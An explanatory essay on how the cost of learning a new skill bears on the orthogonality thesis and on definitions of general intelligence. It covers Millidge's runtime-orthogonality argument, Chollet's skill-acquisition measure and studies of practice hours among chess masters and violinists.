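# The cost of learning a skill as a test of general intelligence in people and AI systems

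## Why the cost of learning a skill matters for the claim that any intelligence can serve any goal

A person of ordinary intelligence can learn chess, the violin or organic chemistry, but starts out unable to do any of them and needs years of practice for each. The per-skill learning cost is the hours, attempts, data, energy or money an agent uses to bring one new skill to a stated level. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, an animal or a program. Researchers study this cost in people and AI systems, partly because they disagree about whether "general" intelligence means being able to do many things or being able to learn them.

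The cost of learning a skill also bears on an older argument in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a very capable AI system need not have humane goals. But an agent with a goal still needs skills to pursue it well, and learning those skills has a cost.

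### The weak and the strong form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. His main reason is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as very simple systems, which may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination may still be hard to build.

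Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to become less efficient, for example, will not stay efficient for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes it twenty years to look up. His remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal of feasible complexity. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goal, a human society could not build an efficient agent even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. He rightly finds that extraordinary. But because his argument allows a million years per goal, it can show that an agent is possible without showing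 how much time and resources building it would take.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that agents of any intelligence can exist with any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry last updated in 2025, also gives a strong form, which is that there is no extra difficulty in an intelligent agent having a given goal, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. He illustrates this with an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have no more trouble than they would. If a goal is hopeless even for well-paid people, an agent's failure to achieve it is due to the difficulty of the goal rather than a flaw in the agent.

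The strong form of the claim is still disputed. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist among all possible minds, but argues that its goal would put it at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a rough, human-scale concept, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep translating it into new terms. That takes computation, and the agent may lose to competitors that don't need to do it. The essay doesn't estimate how much computation this would take. One reader responded with the example of ants, which thrive with very little intelligence because they fit their surroundings so closely.

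Some of the disagreement over the orthogonality thesis comes from its name. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls "orthogonality" a poor choice of word because arguments like Bostrom's establish only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. That is a much weaker claim than that the two are nearly unrelated in the systems people build.

### A planner with a replaceable objective

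The simplest argument for the thesis is a design with three parts: a world model that predicts what will follow from each action, an objective that scores every outcome, and a planner that searches for the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest. If only the objective is replaced, the same intelligence serves a different goal. Armstrong's earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* separates the utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) from an "intelligence module", so demonstrating the thesis only requires swapping one utility function for another.

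The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises any reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, and Armstrong admits that computable approximations to it need impractical amounts of computing power. He also concedes that neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function that someone could swap. Several of his later arguments still rely on separating the goal from the intelligence. If someone could build an oracle, meaning a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, they could attach it to a modest agent with any goal, and the pair would pursue that goal with the oracle's intelligence. This works as an argument about possibility, but it assumes an oracle that predicts equally well in every domain, which is the part that takes the most resources to achieve.

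### Why planners need heuristics

Unaided search quickly becomes impractical as it looks further ahead. A chess player has roughly thirty legal moves in a typical position. Looking ten moves ahead for both sides means twenty choices in a row, which gives 30^20 sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about eleven trillion years to check them all. Most of the games would still be unfinished, so the program would have no win or loss to score.

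The planner needs a heuristic, a learned shortcut that makes search or planning feasible in one domain. The best-known one in chess is the material count, in which a pawn is worth one point, a rook five and a queen nine. A program with this table can stop searching after a few moves, add up the values of the pieces and reject any line that gives away a queen for nothing. Strong players have many thousands of similar but finer shortcuts.

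Suppose the program's owner now changes only the objective. The program must bring one of its knights to all four corners of the board before move forty, and winning no longer matters. The world model is as good as before, but the material count is nearly useless, because a player can lose a queen and two rooks on the way to the fourth corner without doing any worse. The planner has to search unaided or get a new shortcut, perhaps the number of knight's moves to the next corner. So the owner could replace the objective, but doing so removed most of what had made the planner good.

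Not all heuristics are tied to one goal in this way. Straight-line distance helps a driver find any address in a city. There are also general methods for making heuristics. The standard one is to drop a constraint, solve the easier problem that results, and use its solution as a guide to the hard one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a direct path to the exit, which shows which turnings to try first, wherever the exit is. The method works well for mazes and puzzles, but it is harder to see which constraint to drop for a task like playing the violin in tune.

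### What an agent trained on one reward throws away

Beren Millidge states the difficulty most directly in *Orthogonality is expensive*. His argument concerns only orthogonality at runtime, the idea that one finished agent could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, the idea that engineers could build an agent for any goal.

*Orthogonality is expensive* begins with an agent whose planner, world model and objective are separate parts. Such an agent is fully flexible, but full planning at every step takes a great deal of computation. Engineers who use reinforcement learning (training by reward) therefore often amortise the planning, which means doing it in advance, during training, and storing the result. The stored result may be a policy, which maps each situation directly to an action, or a value function, which estimates how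 much reward lies ahead. According to a reader's summary of the paper, a trained policy yields an action after a single pass through the network, whereas a planner would have to search a space of solutions. However, the policy depends on the reward used to train it, and a policy that is excellent for reward A may be very bad for reward B.

Millidge then applies the same reasoning to the world model. When engineers train a system end to end on one reward, as in the original deep Q-learning work, the network learns only the facts about the world that affect that reward. It never learns facts that would matter only for some other reward, so nobody can recover them from the network.

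A toy case gives a feel for the quantities. Imagine a warehouse robot with 1,000 possible locations, each of which has four neighbours.

| What the robot stores | Entries | Work on each trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best next step towards one loading dock | 1,000 | look up each step |
| Best next step towards every location | 1,000,000 | look up each step |
| A map of which locations adjoin which | 4,000 | search up to 1,000 locations |

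A robot with only the first row is quick and needs little storage, but it can run only one errand. The second row covers every destination but takes a thousand times the storage. In a warehouse this small, the map is the best trade-off. But with a slightly more complex goal, such as visiting twenty shelves in the shortest order, the robot has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, orders to compare, so it needs shortcuts again. And if the new goal is to find damaged boxes, none of the three helps, because none contains any information about boxes.

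Millidge argues that an agent ready for every goal must keep information that is irrelevant now but might be relevant to some possible goal, and the range of possible goals is enormous. Such an agent must also forgo methods that exploit the structure of one problem, and it cannot store ready-made answers to one task's recurring patterns at the expense of other tasks. He concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off curve. People and powerful neural networks both sit somewhere along this curve, with their goals, knowledge and planning partly separate and partly entangled. He regards the steepness of the curve as the important question, since it would decide whether the future holds one fully general system, several, or a very large number of specialised ones, but he does not measure it.

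Millidge also calls the trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which is a stronger claim than he needs. According to the theorem, any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well when averaged, with equal weight, over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of options. But almost all of those assignments are patternless, so the theorem does not rule out one method beating another across the problems of a world with structure, where similar actions tend to have similar results. His case is stronger if it rests on the engineering argument about what policies store and leave out.

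Readers objected that none of this counts against the orthogonality thesis, and they were right. The thesis is that agents with all sorts of goals can exist. It does not require that swapping one component could turn one such agent into another. Millidge accepted the criticism, moved his distinction between design and runtime from a footnote into the main text, and wondered whether "well factoredness" might be a better name for his subject. One of the critics still agreed with the substance in the comments on another post about *Orthogonality is expensive*. If two agents have equal computing power but different goals, the critic wrote, one will almost certainly end up knowing more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers.

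So both forms of the thesis survive, but Millidge casts doubt on the separate claim that a single system could effectively pursue any goal it is given. One comment under his post suggests a partial exception. Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, seem able to pursue any goal that was plausible in their training data, and that includes most goals a human would have. This is an impression that the comment doesn't support with measurements. If it holds, much of the resources needed to keep "irrelevant" information were used beforehand, all at once, and are shared across many goals.

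### Learning cost and execution cost

An agent can also avoid this difficulty by learning what it needs when a goal comes up, as people do all the time. Millidge's specialised agent cannot recover the discarded facts from its own network, but those facts still exist in the world. An agent that can collect them again and form new heuristics from them does not need to store heuristics for every possible goal. Such an agent might be general without being prepared for any particular goal in advance.

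Whether this reply works depends on the price, which has two parts. For a goal *g*,

C(*g*) = L(*g*) + *n* × E(*g*)

where L is the learning cost, E is the execution cost of one performance once the skill is in place, and *n* is the number of performances. An agent that refuses to learn and searches from scratch pays some larger amount S each time, so learning is the cheaper course whenever L is less than *n* × (S − E). In chess S is eleven trillion years of computing for a glimpse ten moves ahead. Almost any finite amount of practice is a bargain beside that.

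Suppose, using round numbers for simple arithmetic, that a woman of twenty practises chess for 5,000 hours and then plays 400 serious games of three hours each. She spends 6,200 hours in total, or 15.5 hours per game, of which 12.5 are practice. If she plays 4,000 games instead, the average drops to 4.25 hours. Each game still takes time because good players have to think, but practice lets her play in an afternoon a game she could not have played before.

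The chess player then takes up the violin. Her knowledge of openings and her feel for a weak pawn will not help her hold a bow or hear that a note is flat. She cannot play a concerto on the first day, however hard she tries. If nothing carries over from chess, learning the violin will take her about as much time and practice as chess did, and if something does carry over, it will take less. Nobody who watched her first lesson would conclude that she lacked general intelligence, because she can learn the violin with the same brain, without anyone redesigning her for music.

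The learner, too, has time for only a limited number of skills. Sixty years at 1,000 hours of practice a year is 60,000 hours, enough for twelve skills at 5,000 hours each. She could pursue any one of a vast number of goals, but only a handful of them in one lifetime. "Any goal" therefore cannot mean "all goals" in her case, and it would be odd to hold a machine to the stricter reading. If an AI system could learn an unfamiliar skill to the same standard with similar resources, the grounds for calling her general would seem to apply to it as well, provided that the comparison counts the same things for both. She came to her first lesson with hands, ears and twenty years of upbringing, and the AI system starts with whatever its makers have already trained into it.

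## Deciding whether "general" means able to do or able to learn

On the day of her first violin lesson, the chess player would fail any test of whether she can play the violin. She would probably pass a test of whether she can learn it, though that test would take years. The first test measures ready competence, which is what an agent can do now, without further learning. The second measures learning ability, which is what an agent can learn to do, and how efficiently. Generality in learning ability is called meta-level generality because it concerns how an agent gets its skills, not which skills it has.

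AI researchers have disagreed since the field began about whether to aim for machines that can do tasks or machines that can learn them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts the views of two of the field's founders. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. John McCarthy's view, in a later paraphrase, was that machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. A program that beats every human chess player meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because its programmers prepared it for chess.

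### From the child machine to the robot student

Alan Turing (1950) came to the learning view by estimating how long it would take to program a machine by hand. He thought about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to hold a convincing written conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might fill that storage, if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. As a first approximation, he assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

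The idea that a machine might learn with roughly as much effort as a human dates back to Turing's proposal for a child machine, but he had little evidence for it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a blank notebook, with so little built in that it would be easy to program a copy. Chollet thinks that this picture is probably wrong and that children start with assumptions about objects, other agents, numbers and space. If he is right, children inherit through evolution some of what Turing expected teachers to provide, and a blank machine would take longer to educate than a child.

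Turing also saw that how much training a skill takes depends on how the teacher communicates. A pupil who gets only rewards and punishments learns very little from each one. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to also understand instructions in some language. One sentence can explain castling in chess, but a pupil who had to find the rule by trying illegal moves might need hundreds of games.

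Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, argued in 2005 for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose programs that automate the jobs one by one. But the "employment test" he proposed, which the Foresight Institute quotes in *robo habilis*, requires only that AI programs can perform the jobs people ordinarily do. A thousand separate programs could get the same result on this test as a single system that had learned a thousand jobs.

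The "robot college student test", which Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012, is a better measure of learning. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, lists it beside Nilsson's as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The robot has to enrol at a human university, take classes like the other students and get its degree. It therefore gets the same teaching as they do and has to learn with roughly the resources a student uses. But the test does not control for what the robot already knew, so one that arrived with the whole syllabus in memory could graduate without learning anything.

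In an online exchange about the institute's research agenda, a critic stated the learning view directly. The critic described human-like intelligence as a machine that can solve only certain problems at any given time, but whose learning keeps changing which problems those are. From its present state, it can become almost any other specialist in reasonable time. On this account, examining the machine at a single moment would not reveal its generality. A defender of the agenda agreed that this is probably true of agents with limited computing power, but asked what the learned heuristics were supposed to approximate. He said nobody could yet specify a reliable general problem-solver, even with unlimited computing power.

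The critic also argued that a human-like intelligence with permanently fixed goals is a contradiction in terms, because the same process of change affects everything in the machine. This doesn't follow. People's goals do drift over a lifetime, but someone can learn the violin and still want what she wanted before. The description of learning is more convincing, although it depends heavily on the words "reasonable time". Nobody would call a chess player general if she needed four hundred years to learn the violin, and neither side tried to estimate how long it takes to learn a new skill like this.

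### When learning and competence come apart

In everyday speech, "intelligent" covers both the ability to learn and the ability to do. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk about how advanced AI might develop, points out that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve difficult problems. The expert could still solve them even after losing the ability to learn. In machine learning, the two are usually separate, since engineers train a network and then they or their customers use it, often with no further learning.

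Drexler expects generality to come from the whole process of AI research and development, which would include a service for developing new services, so no single agent would have to be good at everything. He doubts that it makes sense to train one system on everything at once, because he cannot see what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. Anyone measuring learning costs therefore has to decide who or what the learner is. If a company needs three months of its engineers' time to add a skill to its system, those three months are part of the learning cost.

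A related distinction is how a system gets its abilities. In a task-based approach, developers optimise the system separately for each task. In a generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no training on them, by reusing what it learned on different ones. An early example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word of a text, but that did well on other language tasks without further training. People resemble the second kind of system because they can handle tasks that neither evolution nor childhood trained them for, such as tax law.

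The task-based approach works best where data are plentiful, as in driving. It looks much harder for a job like running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate a company, with its staff, rivals and customers, millions of times. The boundary between the approaches is blurred, though. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained against itself and then faced human players, whose style was different. Playing itself and playing humans could count as one task or two.

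This makes existing competence hard to interpret. A system that succeeds at an unfamiliar task on its first attempt may have generalised from something quite different, or it may have been trained on nearly the same task. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guessed that GPT-5 relied on far more but shallower patterns than a child would use. A higher exam score would not confirm or refute this unless the examiner knew how closely the questions resembled the training data.

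### Efficiency relative to what went in

Chollet prefers to measure learning because developers can "buy" skill by writing knowledge of the task into a program or giving it unlimited examples. He describes a simple program that stores game situations with a good move for each, and copies the move from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would fail whenever a situation differed much from all of them.

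Skill is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in AI systems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using a brain that could have learned something else. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its engineers did the thinking and the program only contains the result. Chollet holds that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

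He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. In slightly simplified form, the terms are:

- Scope is the set of tasks that count. For comparisons with people, it should consist of tasks that matter to people.
- Skill is the average score on fresh situations after training. The tester chooses a criterion level, the performance at which the skill counts as learned.
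- Priors are what the learner already has when practice starts. Only information relevant to the task counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that reaches the learner during practice and is still new to it.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution neither the learner's starting state nor the simplest perfect solution to the training situations supplies.

For each task, the learner's score is then roughly

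skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over all the tasks, with more weight on those the tester values more. It also accounts for the different courses of training a learner might go through, so a learner scores lower if only some of them bring it to the criterion level.

Chollet measures the last three quantities in a common unit, as fractions of the information in a solution. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs at the criterion level, and H(*S*) its length. Let H(*S* | *L*) be the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* with the help of the learner's starting state *L*. Then

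priors = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *L*)] / H(*S*)

A learner with nothing relevant scores 0, and one that starts with the whole solution scores 1.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a small example. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, but it would have had to store more. Millidge similarly objected that agents trained on a single reward may discard as irrelevant the information that a later goal requires.

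As an invented example, suppose that the shortest program for playing a certain card game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 100 bits of it, get another 600 from practice games, and have to work out the remaining 300 themselves. The quick learner absorbs everything on its first pass through the practice games. The slow learner absorbs a quarter of the 600 bits on each pass, so it needs four passes. The formula counts whatever is still new to the learner on each pass, which for the slow learner is 600, 450, 300 and 150 bits, or 1,500 in total. A third player starts with 600 bits written in by its developers, gets 300 from practice, and has to work out only 100. All three reach the criterion level, so skill is 1 for each.

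| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Player with much of the game built in | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The player with much of the game built in needs the least practice but gets the lowest score. A tester who looked only at the amount of practice would rank it first. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. Ranking by the practice still needed suits someone who must have a card player by next week. The score is more useful for judging how the same system would do at an unrelated game, where its built-in knowledge of this one won't help.

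Nobody can calculate exact scores under this definition for a real skill, because there is no general method for computing the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Testers have to use substitutes such as hours, attempts or amounts of data. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet aims for a useful definition and doesn't claim that his is the only correct one.

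### Definitions by performance

Many definitions are based only on what a system can do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2024) require performance at or above human level on a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other definitions by whether a system must do tasks or learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it must cover.

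People who define general intelligence as the ability to learn object that testing performance means checking an ever-growing list of tasks. This is only partly fair, since a tester could draw a random sample of tasks, as an exam samples a syllabus. The harder problem is that a sample of existing tasks gives little information about tasks nobody has invented yet. If the tasks are known and fixed, performance is the right thing to measure, as Chollet himself accepts. For example, an employer who needs software to process invoices doesn't need to know how it became good at the task.

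Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of 2007 is harder to classify. They condensed some seventy earlier definitions into one, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, an agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments get more weight.

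Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as a performance definition, and object that no agent with finite resources could do well across such a huge range of environments. But fast learning raises the score, because the agent must act to find out which environment it is in, and it loses reward for as long as it is wrong. A good starting guess raises the score too, and the total does not show how far the agent relied on each. The exact score cannot be computed, because K is another shortest-program length.

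### Whether people are general at all

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, arguing that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he called the brain an approximate Turing machine (a Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program) and wrote that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

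In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied directly to Hassabis in the Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence paper. They write that people are neither universal nor general in his sense. Because their memory, time and attention are finite, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they fail to notice their blind spots.

Both arguments leave out how much time and memory learning a skill takes. Hassabis's "enough time" might be a million years, which is what Armstrong allowed when he argued that an agent with any given goal is possible. If the reply shows that people are specialised, it shows the same of every possible AI system, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular system is as general as a person. For example, a rule that answers yes or no to every string of a hundred binary digits covers about 10^30 strings, and nearly all such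 rules are so irregular that learning one would mean memorising something like 10^30 separate answers, which no person or computer could do.

Chollet has better evidence of human limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The new objective makes their usual heuristics useless, as it did for the chess program that had to visit all four corners. Chollet also mentions that people can hardly solve spatial puzzles in four dimensions. Both examples show limits on what people can do without further practice. If people learned to find the longest route after a month of practice, they would have lacked only a heuristic, not the ability to learn.

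### What Carlsen's losses to computers show

The main example on LeCun's side is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, and ordinary chess programs are much stronger than he is. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards and that people in general are bad at chess.

But losing to an engine shows only how well Carlsen plays. To judge how well he learned, we would also need to know how much practice and instruction he used and what he started with. Suppose one learner's skill can never exceed 100, and every 500 hours of practice halves the gap to that limit. Another learner's limit is 200, but halving the gap takes 5,000 hours. The first learner reaches a skill of 40 in about 370 hours, and the second needs about 1,600. If the criterion level is 150, the second learner reaches it in 10,000 hours, while the first never does. So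 a learner can need less practice for almost every level within its reach and still end up the weaker player.

According to The Decoder, LeCun said that people are poor at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Better lessons would not remove that limit on execution, so his explanation fits a low maximum skill better than bad learning. Carlsen, for example, may have learned chess about as well as anyone could with a human brain. Chollet's definition separates the highest skill a learner could reach after the best possible training from how efficiently the learner gets there.

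The ceiling still limits which goals a person can achieve. Someone who wants to beat a top engine without help will fail, however long she practises, and to that extent Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human adaptation has limits. But if she only wants to own an unbeatable chess player, she can learn to program and write one, which they describe as not particularly difficult. Hassabis made a related point when he said that people invented chess itself, as well as science and the Boeing 747. A test of learning therefore has to specify which tools the person or machine may use.

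### Speed of adaptation and what a tester would record

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general" and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialists to outperform generalists, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This view is compatible with meta-level generality, since one general learner could produce both specialists.

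Learning speed is worth measuring, but the result depends on whether the unit is time or games played. A program that plays 10,000 one-minute games at once plays 14.4 million games in a day. A person playing ten games a day would need nearly 4,000 years to play that many. If the program masters the game in that day, it has learned extremely fast in calendar time, but it may be an extremely slow learner when measured by games played. Developers can also increase speed the same way they can increase skill, by building in most of what the system will need, as with the third card player.

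The standard is also higher than human-level generality. A system that could learn any human job to a professional level, at the same cost as a person, would be as general as a person, but it would not be a Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence because it would not exceed people at those jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so two testers using their definition could choose quite different tasks.

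Each definition would have a tester record something different:

| Definition | What the tester records |
| --- | --- |
| Nilsson's employment test | The share of ordinary jobs that machines can perform |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Performance across cognitive abilities, compared with a well-educated adult |
| Legg and Hutter | Total reward over all computable environments, with simple ones counting most |
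| Robot college student | Whether the robot gets a degree by taking the same classes as people |
| Chollet | Skill reached on new tasks, relative to priors and experience |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | How quickly the system comes to exceed people at a new, useful task |

To compare an AI system with the violin student, a tester would have to choose a piece of music and a standard of playing, and list what each learner could do before the first lesson. The tester would then record the hours, attempts, data and energy each used to reach that standard, starting with the student, whose figures the system has to match.

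## Measuring what mastery costs people in chess, music and science

To fill in the violin student's part of the record, a tester would need a log of her practice from the first lesson until she reached the agreed standard. According to *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019), nobody had yet kept such a log for any group of future experts. Researchers usually find people who are already good at something and ask how much they practised. This method suits chess best because tournament players have ratings, so a researcher can look up when each player reached a given standard.

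### Choosing the standard

Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, estimates that people need less than 50 hours to reach an acceptable level in most everyday skills, such as typing, driving or tennis. Winning tennis tournaments takes vastly more. A tester therefore has to choose a criterion level before measuring how long it takes to learn tennis.

Years in a job are a poor measure of mastery. Ericsson reviews studies in which experienced programmers did not always do better than computer science students, and physics professors at Berkeley were not consistently better than students at introductory problems. General physicians became less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds the longer they had been out of training.

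Chess players have a much better measure in the Elo rating, which depends on their results against other rated players. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% over many games. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, list the usual bands. Class A players are rated 1800 to 2000, experts 2000 to 2200, and masters 2200 or more. International masters are usually above 2400 and grandmasters above 2500.

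Raising the standard of skill by a rating band or two can multiply the hours needed to reach it. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase, who studied how chess masters perceive the board, estimated that a class A player had spent 1,000 to 5,000 hours on the game and a master 10,000 to 50,000. They also thought that becoming a grandmaster took about a decade of intense commitment. Over a decade, 10,000 hours is a little under three hours a day, which is demanding but possible. Fifty thousand hours would be nearly fourteen hours a day, so the upper figure must describe people who had played for much longer.

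### The hours of 34 chess masters

Gobet and Campitelli tested the 1973 estimate on 104 players from Buenos Aires, recruited at tournaments and through a chess club. The players ranged from weak amateurs to three grandmasters. Each filled in a grid with the weekly hours they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, with one row for studying alone and another for practising with others, including tournament games. The researchers multiplied the weekly figures by 52 and used old rating lists to find when players had first reached 2200.

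They could do this for 34 players who had become masters:

| Practice before reaching 2200 | Mean hours | Fewest hours | Most hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The mean is close to the bottom of Simon and Chase's range, but the spread is just as important. At 20 hours a week, the fastest of these players would have needed about three years and the slowest nearly 23. One of them actually became a master in two years and another in 26, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2013).

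The chess player who takes up the violin could master many more skills in her lifetime if she learned quickly. If each skill took her as long as these players took on average to reach master level, her 60,000 hours of lifetime practice would be enough for five skills instead of twelve. At the fastest player's rate she could master nineteen, and at the slowest player's rate she could master two.

Some chess players have reached grandmaster level in less than ten years. Bobby Fischer had his first grandmaster result nine years after he started playing. Magnus Carlsen has said that he hardly played until he was eight, and he became a grandmaster at thirteen. Gobet and Campitelli list several other players who were almost as quick, and suggest that earlier researchers underestimated how much people differ.

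Starting age also matters. Of the players who took up chess seriously by the age of twelve, 24% became international masters or grandmasters, compared with about 2% of those who started later. The relative difference was much smaller at the lower standard of 2000 points, which 76% of the early starters and 55% of the late starters reached. Early starters have more years to practise, but the correlation between an early start and a high rating remained after Gobet and Campitelli controlled for total hours. They think there may be a critical period, an age range in which the brain learns a skill most easily. Alternatively, children who take to chess quickly may become serious about it earlier. In either case, a beginner of twenty probably can't expect to match the average of these masters.

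Gobet and Campitelli also fitted an equation to the players' ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

The logarithm is to base 10, so ten times as much practice with others is associated with a rating 243 points higher. Having had a coach is associated with 168 more points, the same as nearly five times as much practice with others. A coach might not raise a player's rating by that much, since promising players may find it easier to get one. But if coaching even partly explains the difference, the players' own hours understate the total time that went into their skill, because they leave out the coaches' time.

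In a second study of the same sample, *The Role of Practice in Chess*, Campitelli and Gobet compared players' ratings over their careers. After three years of serious play, the masters already had higher ratings than the experts, although both groups had practised for about the same number of hours. Summarising the results in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, Gobet notes that the experts improved little after that despite a great deal of further practice. Hours of practice therefore do not easily explain the gap, but the masters had started younger and may also have practised more effectively.

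Practice hours overlap considerably between levels of skill. Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues (2014) reanalysed earlier studies of chess and music in *Deliberate practice*. Chess Daily News' *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* reports some of their chess figures: the strongest players, whom the article calls grandmasters, had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours, and 13% of intermediate players had practised more than the strongest group's average.

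### Violinists, pianists and composers

Musicians have no equivalent of the Elo rating, so researchers often compare groups of them. The best-known study, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993), compared violin students at three levels of accomplishment. The students estimated how much they had practised alone in each year since they took up the instrument, then kept a diary for a week as a check. The researchers focused on solitary practice because music teachers set exercises at a weekly lesson and students work on them until the next one. They called this deliberate practice, which broadly means structured activity designed to improve performance, with feedback.

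By age twenty, the best violinists had practised alone for more than 10,000 hours on average, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group, according to Macnamara et al. (2014), *Deliberate Practice and Performance*.

In his 2008 book *Outliers*, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the first of these averages into a "10,000-hour rule" for becoming an expert. But 10,000 hours was the average for the best group of violinists at twenty, when they were still students and not yet experts. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours. Students at the academy practised for four to five hours a day, or roughly 1,600 hours a year. At that rate a student with 10,000 hours at twenty would reach 25,000 at about twenty-nine, which fits Ericsson's observation that elite musicians often peak between thirty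 and forty.

Counting every hour of practice in a career would overstate the time needed to learn a skill. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the young ones had practised alone for an average of 17,927 hours and the older ones, aged 52 to 68, for 57,739. The older pianists played no better, because much of their later practice had maintained a skill they already had.

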